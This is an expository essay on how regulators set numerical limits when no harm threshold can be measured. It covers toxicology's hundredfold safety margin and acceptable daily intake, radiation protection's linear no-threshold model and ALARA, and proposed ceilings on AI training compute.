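# Regulatory limits set without a known harm threshold: toxicology, radiation protection, climate policy and ceilings on AI training compute

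## Why a harm threshold may be impossible to find

A regulatory limit is the largest amount of something hazardous that a law or an official body allows, such as the milligrams of a pesticide residue in a day's food or the radiation dose in a year. Choosing the limit is fairly simple when scientists know the level at which harm begins. For many hazards nobody has known that level, and regulators have had to set a limit anyway. Toxicologists took doses that had seemed harmless to animals and divided them by a margin, often 100. Radiation protection bodies adopted the working assumption that no dose is entirely safe. Governments adopted 2°C, and later 1.5°C, as the most that the world should warm. Since 2023 several groups have proposed a similar limit on the computation that developers may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model.

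Regulators in these fields face much the same practical difficulty. A limit has to be one number so that an inspector can tell whether a factory or a reactor complies with it, but the evidence seldom points to one number. Usually there is clear evidence of harm in people or animals with large exposures and nothing clear in those with small ones, and the exposures that matter to the public fall in the unclear range. That range may contain a harm threshold, a level of exposure below which the harm does not occur. If regulators could find it, they could set the limit just below it.

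### Curves with and without a threshold

A dose-response curve relates the amount of exposure to the size or probability of harm. The simplest is a straight line, R(d) = R₀ + kd, where R₀ is the risk without any exposure, d is the dose and k is the risk that each unit of dose adds. On this curve, even the smallest dose adds some risk. Radiation regulators assume this for cancer and call it the linear no-threshold model. A curve with a threshold T stays flat at R₀ until the dose reaches T, then rises as R(d) = R₀ + k(d − T).

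*Cancer risks attributable to low doses of ionizing radiation* (Brenner, Doll and colleagues, 2003) shows five curves that all fit the same high-dose data. Two are the straight line and the threshold. A third rises steeply at first and then flattens, and if it is right, a straight line drawn down from the high doses understates the danger of small ones. The line overstates that danger if either of the other two is right. One of these starts almost flat and then steepens, and the other dips below the background risk because small doses protect.

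The World Health Organization's definition of a threshold, which the European Food Safety Authority quotes in its 2017 *Guidance on the assessment of the biological relevance of data*, allows the threshold dose to differ between effects, between people, and even in the same person at different times. A population may therefore have no threshold even if every individual has one. If some people are always on the verge of an illness, any extra dose will cause it in a few of them.

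Toxicologists disagree about how often this happens. In *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception*, Rhomberg, Goodman and colleagues (2011) defend thresholds for most harms other than cancer because living bodies correct small disturbances. They argue that differences in sensitivity spread the responses over a wider range of doses without making the curve straight. They suspect that errors in measuring exposure explain the straight lines epidemiologists have seen running down to low exposures. *A path forward in the debate over health impacts*, a paper on chemicals that interfere with hormones, cites toxicologists who think it impossible to define a threshold for a whole population. It also concedes that observation can neither prove nor disprove a threshold, because every method of measurement has a smallest effect it can detect. Both camps therefore argue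 from biological mechanism. Rhomberg and colleagues seem right that a mechanism has to be argued chemical by chemical, but that leaves regulators with no firm basis for judging the many chemicals whose mechanism nobody has worked out.

### What a count of zero can rule out

Suppose researchers give a chemical to 100 animals and none falls ill. If the true risk were 1% per animal, the chance that all 100 would stay healthy would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so this result would not be surprising. If the true risk were 3%, the chance would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%.

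The general rule comes from the chance of seeing no cases in n animals, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true risk is p. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small risks ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Any smaller risk would produce no cases more than one time in twenty, so the experiment cannot exclude it at the customary 95% confidence. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented the rule to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a death, and advised using it for n above 30.

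If 100 animals are tested and none is harmed, the risk could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean 30,000 people in a population of a million. To lower that upper bound to one in 100,000, researchers would need to test 300,000 animals and find no cases. Laboratories do not run such tests. As *Risks, risk assessment and risk competence in toxicology* explains, establishing even an effect in one animal in 100 or 1,000 would take an unjustifiable number of animals, so toxicologists test high doses and extrapolate downwards.

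That is the easy case, because the illness never occurs without the exposure. Cancer does, so researchers have to detect a few extra cases against a background that fluctuates by chance. If the added risk is proportional to dose, the number of extra cases grows as n × d, where n is the number of people studied and d is the dose, while the chance fluctuation in the background grows as √n. Keeping the ratio between them constant requires n to rise as 1/d², so halving the dose quadruples the number of people needed. Brenner and colleagues illustrate this in millisieverts (mSv), units of radiation dose weighted for biological effect. If 500 people were enough to measure the effect of 1,000 mSv, a study would need 50,000 people at 100 mSv and about 5 million at 10 mSv. A return flight between New York and London gives a passenger about 0.1 mSv, and by the same arithmetic a study of that dose would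 need 50 billion people.

The starting figure of 500 is only illustrative, and the real requirements may be larger. Detecting the 5% rise in cancer that the linear model predicts at 100 mSv would take two perfectly matched groups of 100,000 people, according to a graph from the United Nations committee on radiation effects adapted in *Importance of Engaging in Dialogue with the Population After a Nuclear Accident*.

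A dose labelled as having no observed adverse effect may still cause harm. Many chemical limits start from such a dose, the NOAEL (no observed adverse effect level), which is the highest tested dose at which researchers saw no harm. More, Bampidis and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*, point out that the size of the effect at that dose is unknown. Across the studies they examined, the estimated effect at the NOAEL averaged close to 10% for harms that an animal either has or lacks, and 5% for harms measured on a continuous scale. Small or insensitive studies also tend to yield higher NOAELs, which make a chemical look safer, because effects that a better study would detect go unnoticed.

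Human data have the same problem and are messier. In *Safe Dose?*, Schneiderman (1974), a statistician at the US National Cancer Institute, reexamined lung cancer figures for retired American asbestos workers. In the three lowest-exposure groups combined, deaths were 167% of the number expected (95% confidence interval 93% to 275%). The interval includes 100%, so the excess was not significant by the usual convention, but it also includes nearly three times the expected number of deaths. For cancers of the digestive system, Schneiderman found that merging some of the exposure groups turned an erratic scatter into an orderly rise with dose. He concluded that careful people could reach opposite views on whether a threshold existed from the same well-collected data, and that establishing a safe dose was "effectively an unsolvable problem" for statistics.

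### Questions that science can state but not answer

Schneiderman called such problems trans-scientific, a term he took from *Science and Trans-Science* (1972) by the physicist Alvin Weinberg. Weinberg, then director of the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was writing amid a bitter American dispute over radiation from nuclear power stations. He applied the term to questions that "can be asked of science" but that science cannot answer. Such a question is about a fact, is put in plain scientific language, and may well have a true answer that nobody is in a position to find.

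Weinberg's main example was genetic damage in mice. Experiments at high doses had shown that about 30 roentgens of X-rays double the natural mutation rate. For X-rays, a roentgen is roughly one rem, or 1,000 millirems, so if the response is linear, 150 millirems (1.5 mSv) should raise the mutation rate by 150/30,000, or 0.5%. That dose is close to the average of 170 millirems a year then permitted for groups of people living near a nuclear installation. Weinberg estimated that testing the prediction directly would take about 8 billion mice at 95% confidence, and 195 million at 60%. Raising the dose thirtyfold, to imitate what a woman might receive over her child-bearing years, would reduce the number to some 10 million, about what the inverse-square rule predicts, but the experiment would still show the effect only in mice.

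This argument contains two claims. The first is that the experiment, though possible in principle, would be absurdly expensive in practice. The second is that no finite experiment, whatever its budget, can prove that something is totally harmless. Only the first claim can weaken with time. Weinberg himself mentioned indirect evidence that the dose-response curve for X-rays bends at low doses, though he thought it suggestive at best.

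Another example, the risk of a catastrophic reactor accident, did not involve a dose. Engineers had calculated the chance of such an accident at about one in ten million per reactor per year by multiplying the failure rates of components. Nobody could show that the calculation covered every way a reactor might fail. Testing it directly would mean running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, which at the calculated rate would produce one accident on average.

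Weinberg thought scientists should still take part in debates over such questions but say where their knowledge stopped, and he complained that neither side in the radiation dispute had been willing to do so. He thought the remaining questions should go to public hearings with cross-examination and, where values were at stake, to politics.

### Four choices behind every limit

If the harm threshold can't be measured, whoever sets a limit has to choose which quantity to limit, which number to set, who bears the burden of proof, and how to revise the number later.

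The measured quantity is often a proxy for what causes the harm. The asbestos researchers calculated a worker's dose by multiplying the number of dust particles in a cubic foot of air by the years the worker had breathed it. Not all of the dust was asbestos, and workers changed jobs, so each worker's dose was an approximation. A limit in those units would have controlled dust, but it would have limited cancer risk only to the extent that dust levels tracked asbestos levels.

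The number itself depends on the dose-response curve the regulator assumes, and the data give little help in choosing one. Schneiderman describes how an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration compared three common mathematical models of dose and response. The models' predictions were nearly identical over a 256-fold range of doses and diverged only far below it, where the dose carrying a one-in-a-million risk was noticeably higher under one model than under the others. A regulator who would rather not rely on a curve can set the limit some margin below the lowest dose known to be harmful, or below the highest one that seemed harmless, but then has to decide how wide the margin should be.

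Schneiderman asked whether officials should treat the asbestos result as a sign of safety, since it showed no significant excess, or as a warning, since its upper bound was so high. Neither rule works if applied strictly, because an official who must prove harm before acting cannot act on a hazard that only small studies have examined, and a manufacturer who must prove harmlessness can never sell anything. Working systems fall between the two, usually by prescribing the tests a seller must run and accepting a finding of no harm once a safety margin is added. The geneticist James Crow suggested sharing the burden of proof differently, by converting the hazard of each chemical into an equivalent dose of radiation, capping the total at 170 millirems, and making the manufacturers of old and new products argue over which should stay. Schneiderman liked the competition but doubted that the hazards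 could simply be added, because some multiply each other, as smoking and asbestos do.

Regulators can revise a limit without knowing more about the harm. By 1972, according to Weinberg, engineers could build reactors that emitted a hundredth or less of what the 170-millirem standard allowed, and regulators were lowering the standard accordingly. Nobody had settled what 170 millirems does to people, but the question had become less important because the doses in dispute were much closer to zero.

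### The same problem in AI training

Developers measure the computation used to train an AI model in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the total over a training run "a key determinant of model capabilities." A compute ceiling prohibits training any model with more than a stated number of FLOP. Writers on AI often call that number a "compute threshold", but it is a regulatory limit, not an estimate of where harm begins. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a ceiling and acknowledges that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. Existing models provide evidence only about the scales that developers have tried. The harm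 that Scher and colleagues fear most, human extinction, has not happened at any scale, so there are no high-dose data to extrapolate from, and the problem is closer to Weinberg's reactor accident than to his mice. FLOP is also a shifting proxy for capability, because training methods and data improve and the same number of operations yields a more capable model each year.

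## 1925–1961: Limits set by dividing an observed dose by a margin

The earliest rules for protecting X-ray staff set no dose limit. The German Roentgen Society issued guidelines in 1913, citing the deaths of radiologists, and British recommendations of 1915 and 1921 prescribed maximum working hours and minimum leisure, according to the National Academies' *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine*. In 1925 the physicist Arthur Mutscheller proposed a numerical limit, a tolerance dose that a worker could absorb month after month without apparent injury. Nearly thirty years later, two toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a similar rule for chemicals in food. Researchers in both fields assumed that a harm threshold existed. Since nobody could locate it, they set the limit at a fraction of an observed dose.

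### A hundredth of the dose that reddens skin

Radiologists of the 1920s measured X-ray treatments in erythema doses, each the amount that reddened a patient's skin a week or more after a single sitting. The unit was crude because the reddening depended on the patient's age and complexion and on the observer's eyesight. Mutscheller studied several well-run X-ray installations and calculated that their staff absorbed about a hundredth of an erythema dose a month. At that rate, an operator working 200 hours a month would take 20,000 hours, or about eight years, to accumulate a full erythema dose. Mutscheller treated any lower rate as harmless.

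Hermann Wintz, a German radiologist, described this calculation in the League of Nations' *Protective Measures against Dangers resulting from the Use of Radium* (1931), written with the help of Walther Rump. Wintz converted the result into roentgens (r), a unit that measures X-rays by the electric charge they release in air. A survey had put the average skin-reddening dose at roughly 600 r, so a hundredth of that dose per month was 6 r, or 0.24 r a day over 25 working days.

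In 1934 the body now called the International Commission on Radiological Protection adopted a limit of 0.2 r a day for workers. Its American counterpart chose 0.1 r a day, in 1936 according to the National Academies, and the Manhattan Project applied that limit to its workers. Over a working year of 300 days, the American limit allowed 30 r, or about 300 mSv.

Mutscheller's hundredth described what staff in good clinics already received, as a fraction of the dose that reddens skin, which was the unit radiologists had available. Nobody had chosen 100 as a safety margin. Skin reddening was also a poor guide to the harm to staff. Wintz pointed out in the League of Nations report that tissue recovers between small doses, so even ten times Mutscheller's intensity would never redden the skin. Staff who had received some hundred times as much in earlier years showed changes in their blood while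 their skin looked normal. Skin damage, and in some cases cancer, followed only after years of still higher doses.

Other estimates of a harmless dose varied widely. The lowest that Wintz listed was 1 r a month, while the radiologists Barclay and Cox had reported that one person tolerated about 4 r a day, roughly a hundred times as much, for six years without ill effects. Clinics in Cleveland and New York had measured at most about 24 r a year among their staff and found no blood changes. By comparison, the international and American limits differed only by a factor of two. Wintz's own experience suggested that ten times Mutscheller's figure was safe, but he kept Mutscheller's figure because he thought safety standards should err on the strict side. The radiation he had measured in his own treatment rooms never reached that level.

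Wintz reasoned that a truly harmless dose would neither damage cells nor stimulate them, and that determining it exactly "would seem to be impossible". He settled for a dose at which doctors could detect no change in the body with the methods they had. Toxicologists later based their limits on almost the same definition.

### The hundredfold margin for chemicals in food

Arnold Lehman and O. Garth Fitzhugh published their rule in "100-Fold Margin of Safety" (1954). They took the highest dose that had caused no observed harm in a long-term animal study and divided it by 100. The FDA needed a rule it could apply quickly. Fitzhugh recalled in the *Oral History of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (1980) that before the post-war boom in additives, he and a colleague had listed perhaps a dozen food chemicals worth studying. After the war he made a card for each new substance the agency learned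 of, and he gave up at 10,000.

Dourson and Stara (1983), in *Regulatory History and Experimental Support of Uncertainty (Safety) Factors*, summarize what Lehman and Fitzhugh wanted their single hundredfold margin to cover. People might be more sensitive than the test species, and some people more sensitive than others. Laboratory animals are healthy, whereas many consumers are ill. The additives and contaminants in a normal diet might also strengthen one another's effects. Lehman and Fitzhugh had a little evidence on the difference between species, since people seemed four to ten times as sensitive as dogs or rats to arsenic and fluorine in food.

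When a historian asked in 1980 why they had picked 100, the retired FDA pharmacologists gave several answers. Fitzhugh said they had looked at substances already used in food or drugs and compared the doses that harmed people with those that animals tolerated. Bert Vos thought 100 had seemed so extravagant that nobody could be wrong by more than that. Geoffrey Woodard suggested they had perhaps "got the figure first" and justified it afterwards. He also remembered a colleague's list of some 300 chemicals, on which lethal doses in animals were on average about ten times a comparable human figure. The group had then multiplied that by another ten, a "nice round number", for safety.

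These are memories from 26 years later, and Woodard's may have been influenced by the explanation that had become standard by then. Even if accurate, his account supports the figure less than it seems to. If the gap between animals and people was tenfold on average, it was wider for some chemicals, and for those it would have used up the first factor of ten and part of the second.

In the standard explanation, the first factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than animals, and the second for some people being more sensitive than others. *Frawley*, an unsigned set of notes on the former FDA toxicologist John Frawley, quotes a 1965 talk in which he gave this explanation, called the margin an "ignorance factor" and complained that it was too large. By then he worked for the chemical company Hercules.

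The two factors of ten multiply to 100, which leaves no allowance for chemicals acting together. Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013), in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, trace how the allowance for mixtures faded from official explanations between the 1970s and the early 1980s. The overall factor stayed at 100, although it was now meant to cover fewer unknowns. Toxicologists later tested each factor of ten against data, but neither had such support in the 1950s.

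### The acceptable daily intake

The rule became international through the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives, which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization run together. The committee has met since 1956, according to the FAO. It considered the margin in Geneva in June 1957 and concluded that a factor of 100 gave an adequate margin of safety "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary". Martin and colleagues describe the factor as arbitrary. The committee gave some of the same reasons as Lehman and Fitzhugh, and added that a test uses few animals while millions of people may eat the chemical, and that nobody knows exactly how much they eat.

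The committee also changed the unit from the concentration of a chemical in the diet, which Lehman and Fitzhugh had used, to milligrams per kilogram of body weight. An adult rat eats about 5% of its weight a day and a person about 2.5%, so food with a hundredth of the concentration in the rat's diet would give a person a two-hundredth of the rat's dose per kilogram of body weight. For a chemical tested in rats, the new unit roughly halved the margin, although the factor stayed at 100.

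In the early 1960s the WHO defined the result as the acceptable daily intake (ADI), the daily dose that appears, on the facts then known, to be "without appreciable risk" over a whole lifetime. The formula is

ADI = NOAEL / 100,

with both quantities in milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. In fixing the NOAEL, toxicologists disregard differences from the unexposed animals that are too small to be significant, and changes that they judge harmless.

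An invented pesticide shows how a regulator gets from an animal study to a legal limit on food. A laboratory feeds groups of 50 rats for two years on diets containing 0, 20, 100 or 500 mg of the pesticide per kilogram of food. Rats on the highest dose develop liver damage, and none of the others do. The NOAEL is therefore 100 mg per kilogram of food. Since a rat eats 5% of its weight each day, this equals

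100 × 0.05 = 5 mg per kilogram of body weight per day.

Dividing by 100 gives an ADI of 0.05 mg per kilogram. A person weighing 60 kg may then take in

0.05 × 60 = 3 mg a day.

If heavy consumers eat half a kilogram of the treated fruit a day and meet the pesticide nowhere else, the fruit may contain at most

3 / 0.5 = 6 mg per kilogram.

If farmers also spray the pesticide on wheat, and bread adds 1 mg to the daily diet, only 2 mg remains for the fruit and its limit falls to 4 mg per kilogram. The European Food Safety Authority uses the same final division to set the maximum safe concentration of an additive in animal feed, dividing the animal's safe daily dose by the amount of feed it eats. *Animal dietary exposure* sets out this method.

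The answer depends heavily on which doses the laboratory tested. If it had also tested 250 mg and found no damage, every later figure would be two and a half times as high, though the pesticide would be no safer.

Group size also matters because, by the 3/n rule, finding no liver damage in 50 rats cannot exclude a risk of up to 6% at the NOAEL. If liver damage has a threshold not far below that dose, dividing by 100 removes the risk. If the risk is instead proportional to dose, the division would leave a risk of up to 0.06%, or 600 cases in a million people, even if people were no more sensitive than rats.

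For some substances the choice of factor hardly matters. Zeaxanthin is a yellow plant pigment that companies also make synthetically. The review *Zeaxanthin* reports that mice and rats showed no harm at 1,000 mg per kilogram in 13-week studies, but a European panel used the lower NOAEL of 150 mg from a two-generation rat study. Dividing this by 200 instead of the usual 100 gave an ADI of 0.75 mg per kilogram, or 53 mg a day for a 70 kg adult. A factor of 100 would have allowed 105 mg. The applicant had asked for approval of only 2 mg a day, so either factor would have led to the same decision.

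### What justified the margins

Both fields argued mainly from experience, which was weaker evidence than it sounded because it came from small numbers of people and animals. Known injuries were of little help either. In the League of Nations report, Wintz explained that nobody could reconstruct the doses received by injured early X-ray workers. He thought that photographic chemicals, disinfectants and bad air had also contributed to their injuries.

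Engineers had long used safety factors with better evidence of where failure begins. According to *Safety Factors*, the factor in engineering is usually the ratio of the largest load a structure can bear to the load it will carry. An engineer can measure that largest load by loading sample beams until they break. A toxicologist using the factor of 100 knew only the dose at which one experiment had found no effect.

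Much of the case for these numbers was that people could comply with them. Wintz warned that excessive strictness would restrict the medical use of X-rays, and he argued for a limit that modern clinics could already meet. Fitzhugh, of the FDA, remembered companies objecting that so large a factor was unreasonable, but the agency kept it. One rule for every applicant spared its small staff from negotiating a separate margin for each of thousands of chemicals. In 1980 Woodard told FDA interviewers that the figure was "gospel in toxicology". Using a standard figure was a sensible way to run an agency, but long use did not make it a better estimate of where harm begins.

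The method also worked only if experimenters could raise the dose, and Vos gave irradiated food as a case where they could not. To demonstrate a hundredfold margin for a preservative, a laboratory can feed animals a hundred times the expected amount. But a person's whole diet might be irradiated, and no animal can eat a hundred times as much food. Using a stronger dose of radiation instead would turn the food into something different from what people would eat.

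### Delayed and inherited harm

A dose can seem harmless because the harm has not yet had time to appear. In 37 cases reported in *Early X-ray workers*, cancer developed about nine years after the person started work, with a range of 4 to 14 years. Barclay and Cox's reassuring case covered only six years. According to Wintz, reliable measurements of staff doses had become possible only recently, in clinics with fully enclosed tubes. Most workers with known exposures had therefore not been observed long enough to show whether those exposures caused cancer.

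Two-year animal studies dealt with part of this problem, because two years is most of a rat's life and gives a tumour time to develop. If a study still missed a cancer, regulators could not count on noticing the mistake later in people. W. H. Summerson, head of the FDA's Bureau of Science, argued in 1968 that cancer often appears ten years or more after exposure. By then, he said in remarks quoted in *Frawley*, diets and additives would have changed so much that tracing a cancer to one additive would be almost impossible.

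Inherited damage was harder still to detect, because it appears in the descendants of the person exposed. A doctor who examined an X-ray worker every month could not detect mutations in the worker's sperm or eggs. The geneticist Hermann Muller argued from experiments on fruit flies in the 1920s and 1930s that any dose of radiation could cause heritable mutations, and that their number was proportional to the dose. If so, dividing a dose by 100 would reduce the number of mutations by the same factor, but not to zero.

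Protection standards took a long time to reflect this argument. Klos and Rentetzi (2026), in *The Genesis of the Linear No-Threshold Hypothesis*, attribute the delay to unresolved scientific disputes, institutional caution and the difficulty of turning genetic theory into binding rules. The American radiation committee dropped the term "tolerance dose" in 1954, the year Lehman and Fitzhugh published their hundredfold margin.

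## 1955–1977: Radiation limits without a safe dose

In 1954 the American radiation committee dropped the term "tolerance dose" in favour of "permissible dose", because radiation seemed to produce gene mutations at every dose. "Strictly speaking there is no such thing as a tolerance dose", it wrote in a handbook that the Health Physics Society quotes. Over the next twenty years radiation protection bodies applied the same reasoning to cancer. They could no longer call doses below their limits harmless, so they needed a new way to justify the limits.

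### From mutations to leukaemia

Muller's fruit-fly experiments, which won him the 1946 Nobel Prize, used intense X-rays. The toxicologist Edward Calabrese (2022), in *Linear Non-Threshold (LNT) historical discovery milestones*, puts the dose rate at 100 million times natural background. Such experiments could not show whether a small or slow dose also causes mutations, so other geneticists tested this. S. P. Ray-Chaudhuri irradiated flies at very low intensity and concluded that only the total dose mattered. The geneticist Curt Stern led two further experiments as part of the Manhattan Project. Warren Spencer gave flies short exposures and found that mutations increased in proportion to the dose. Ernst Caspari spread the dose over a longer time and found no increase, which suggested a threshold. Stern suspected that Caspari's unexposed flies had mutated unusually often, which hid the effect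 of the radiation. He and Delta Uphoff repeated the work, and in 1949 they published a one-page summary supporting the view that mutations are proportional to dose.

In 1955 the US National Academy of Sciences set up a genetics panel as part of a wider study of atomic radiation. The panel held that every dose causes mutations and that the damage accumulates without repair. In the summary printed in *Science*, it also asked whether many atomic power plants and more weapons testing would make matters worse. In a draft press release announcing the whole study in June 1956, the National Academy of Sciences (1956) warned that radiation from any source, including medical X-rays and the natural environment, was harmful to life.

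Fallout from bomb tests made the question urgent. It gave very small doses to almost everyone, and people could not avoid it by changing jobs, as they could with workplace exposure. The fallout contained strontium-90, which has a half-life of 29 years and collects in the bones and teeth of growing children because it behaves chemically like calcium.

In May 1957 Edward B. Lewis, a geneticist at the California Institute of Technology, extended the argument to cancer in the lead article of *Science*. He found that leukaemia cases among people who had received high doses, including atomic bomb survivors, rose roughly in proportion to dose. This suggested to him that leukaemia begins with a mutation in a single body cell. Geneticists had found no threshold for mutations down to 25 roentgens, so Lewis thought a threshold for leukaemia unlikely. Most specialists had supposed there was one, perhaps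 near 50 roentgens. The chemist Linus Pauling and others used Lewis's risk estimate to calculate how many people the bomb tests would kill.

Lewis had combined two sets of evidence, neither of which covered doses as low as those from fallout. Twenty-five roentgens is about 250 mSv. When he presented his analysis to Congress in June 1957, he started an argument there that lasted years. The pathologist Austin Brues responded in 1959 with a critique of the linear theory. In the hearing record *Radiation Standards, Including Fallout*, a congressional subcommittee remarked that witnesses had "belabored" its members with evidence for and against a threshold.

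### The straight line as a working assumption

Written for the added risk alone, the linear no-threshold model (LNT) is

added risk = k × d,

with the dose d in sieverts. In *Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1977), usually called Publication 26, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) set k for fatal cancer at about 0.01 per sievert. A dose of 10 mSv, or 0.01 Sv, then adds a risk of 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000.

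Because the line is straight, one can also add up different people's doses to get a collective dose, measured in person-sieverts. If each of 100 million people receives 1 mSv, the collective dose is 100,000 person-sieverts and the model predicts 1,000 deaths. If there is a threshold above 1 mSv, the predicted number is zero, and no survey could show which prediction is right.

ICRP adopted the model while accepting that it might be wrong. In its 1965 recommendations, it said that nobody knew whether a threshold existed and that it saw "no practical alternative" to assuming a linear relationship. It thought this assumption was unlikely to understate the risk. *Response to Calabrese and Selby* (Little, Ainsbury and colleagues, 2025) quotes the recommendations at length.

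By 1977 ICRP had more to say about how the line might mislead. In many experiments the effect E followed the curve

E = aD + bD²,

where D is the dose and a and b are constants. At small doses the squared term almost vanishes and the curve is close to a straight line. At large doses it dominates. Suppose a and b both equal 1. A dose of 2 then has an effect of 2 + 4 = 6, or 3 per unit of dose, while a very small dose has an effect of about 1 per unit. A line drawn down from the large dose would overstate the small risk threefold. ICRP therefore thought it right to reduce some estimates that came from high doses. In its *Statement from the 1978 Stockholm Meeting* (1978) it added that it intended its risk factors as realistic estimates for doses up to the limit.

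It had another argument for proportionality that did not depend on high-dose data. Everybody already receives natural radiation, then estimated at about 1 mSv a year, and a nuclear plant adds only a little to that dose. Almost any smooth curve is nearly straight over such a small range of doses. This is a good argument that risk rises in a straight line over that range, but it leaves the slope unknown, and the slope would be zero below a threshold.

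The assumption also made limits easier to administer. If risk rises in a straight line with dose, an extra millisievert adds the same risk whatever a person has already received, so a regulator can limit workplace doses without counting natural radiation or hospital X-rays. With a threshold, the regulator would need to know each worker's total dose.

ICRP thought that overestimating radiation risk could cause harm, because an exaggerated figure might lead people to replace a use of radiation with something more dangerous. It advised great caution in using its estimates to compare radiation with the alternatives.

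### Calabrese's charge of misconduct

Calabrese has argued for more than a decade that LNT owes its adoption to scientific error and dishonesty, which he calls perhaps the most significant case of scientific misconduct in American history. He says Muller's X-rays mostly deleted genes rather than mutating them, and that Muller wrongly assumed cells cannot repair genetic damage. According to Calabrese, Muller had also seen Caspari's threshold result before giving his Nobel lecture in December 1946 and left it out. The 1956 panel's members produced widely differing estimates of the genetic harm from a given dose, and Calabrese accuses them of hiding the disagreement so that their recommendations would carry more weight. He also says they refused to count as evidence a ten-year study of the children of atomic bomb survivors, which had found no effect.

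Calabrese acknowledges long-standing support from the US Air Force and the ExxonMobil Foundation, and says that neither had any part in the work. His charges need an answer regardless of his funding.

Defenders of the panel find the genetic experiments of the 1940s consistent with one another and deny that the panel concealed its members' estimates. Calabrese wrote a detailed rebuttal to one such defence, a 2016 letter by Beyea, and repeated his call for a misconduct inquiry. The charge that Caspari's result was suppressed seems overstated, since Caspari and Stern published it in *Genetics* in 1948 along with their doubts about it. Muller's silence in Stockholm is harder to excuse if he knew of the result, though a single contested experiment would hardly have settled whether a safe dose exists.

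In September 2025, Little and about forty other radiation scientists replied to a letter by Calabrese and the geneticist Paul Selby, who had attacked the mouse data that William Russell supplied to the 1956 panel. Little's group says LNT rests mainly on evidence of cancer in exposed people, supported by cell biology and a deliberate choice to be cautious, and not at all on studies of inherited damage. They consider ICRP's 1965 reasoning still valid.

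This answer works well for the present standard but is incomplete for the 1950s. The American committee cited mutations when it dropped the tolerance dose, and Lewis relied on them in his argument about leukaemia. Calabrese is right that genetics did much to end the belief in a threshold. But even if Muller was wrong about repair, that would not by itself refute the model. Russell reported in 1958 that mice repair some of the damage when the dose arrives slowly. Repair can make the dose-response line less steep without creating a threshold, and ICRP allowed for a lower risk at low dose rates in 1977. Later findings about people exposed to low doses are part of the American dispute of 2015–2026.

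### From "lowest possible" to "reasonably achievable"

If a threshold exists, reducing a worker's dose further below it has no benefit. Under LNT, every reduction lowers the risk, but a limit alone gives an employer no reason to go below it. Radiation protection bodies therefore added a duty to reduce doses below the limit.

The idea of minimizing exposure dates from the Manhattan Project, and ICRP changed its wording several times. Its first post-war recommendations called for exposures at "the lowest possible level". Taken literally, that duty could never be met, because an employer can always add more lead shielding. During the 1950s ICRP moved to "practicable", which let engineers object that a measure could not be carried out. In 1965 it chose "as low as is readily achievable" and added economic and social considerations. In 1973 "readily" became "reasonably". Publication 26 called for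 keeping all exposures "as low as reasonably achievable, economic and social factors being taken into account", abbreviated ALARA.

The change from "readily" to "reasonably" could make the duty stricter. A difficult or expensive measure is not readily achievable, but it may be reasonably achievable if it spares enough people enough radiation. Someone then has to decide how large the reduction in exposure must be to justify the difficulty or expense.

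### The three principles of Publication 26

ICRP distinguished two kinds of harm. Cataracts and skin damage become more severe as the dose rises and probably have thresholds, so a limit can prevent them altogether. Cancer and inherited defects are stochastic effects, meaning that a larger dose makes them more probable but no more severe. ICRP aimed to hold their probability to an acceptable level.

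ICRP could still use the older method for the eye. It judged that 15 Sv over a working life would not cloud the lens enough to interfere with sight. Spread over 50 years, this gave a limit of 0.3 Sv a year. Three years later ICRP halved the limit because it had learned that slight clouding at that dose might worsen without further exposure.

Where no threshold could be assumed, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) relied on three principles. Justification forbids any use of radiation that does not bring a net benefit. Optimisation requires doses from every justified use to be kept as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). Dose limits cap what any one person may receive, whatever the benefit to others.

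The limit for workers was 50 mSv a year to the whole body. When radiation reached only some organs, ICRP multiplied the dose to each organ by its share of the total risk and capped the sum at 50 mSv. The lung's share was 0.12, so a worker whose lungs alone were exposed could receive a lung dose of 50/0.12, or about 417 mSv. The thyroid's share of 0.03 would have allowed 1,667 mSv, but a separate limit capped the dose to any single tissue at 500 mSv.

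### How far to reduce a dose

ICRP wrote the net benefit of an activity as

B = V − (P + X + Y),

where V is its gross benefit, P the basic cost of production, X the cost of protection and Y the cost of the harm that the radiation does. Adding shielding changes X and Y but leaves V and P as they were. The best level of protection is therefore the one at which X + Y is smallest. If S is the collective dose, this happens where

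dX/dS = −dY/dS.

An employer should keep reducing the dose until the next reduction would cost more than the harm it avoids. Under LNT, the cost of the harm, Y, is proportional to the collective dose, S, so Y = αS, where α is the money value of avoiding one person-sievert. The employer should therefore buy any protection that costs less than α per person-sievert avoided.

Suppose a plant has 100 workers who each receive 10 mSv a year, for a collective dose of 1 person-sievert. If α is $100,000 per person-sievert and the risk is 0.01 deaths per person-sievert, preventing one death is valued at $10 million. The engineers can add three measures, one after another.

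| Protection in place | Yearly cost of protection (X) | Collective dose (person-Sv) | Cost of harm (Y) | X + Y | Cost per person-Sv saved by the latest step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | $0 | 1.00 | $100,000 | $100,000 | – |
| Shielding | $20,000 | 0.50 | $50,000 | $70,000 | $40,000 |
| Shielding and long-handled tools | $40,000 | 0.25 | $25,000 | $65,000 | $80,000 |
| Shielding, tools and a robot | $90,000 | 0.15 | $15,000 | $105,000 | $500,000 |

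The plant should buy the shielding and the tools, which bring the average dose down to 2.5 mSv. It should not buy the robot, which would cost $50,000 a year to save 0.1 person-sievert, or one death every thousand years. Every worker was already well below the 50 mSv limit, so the limit would have required none of these purchases.

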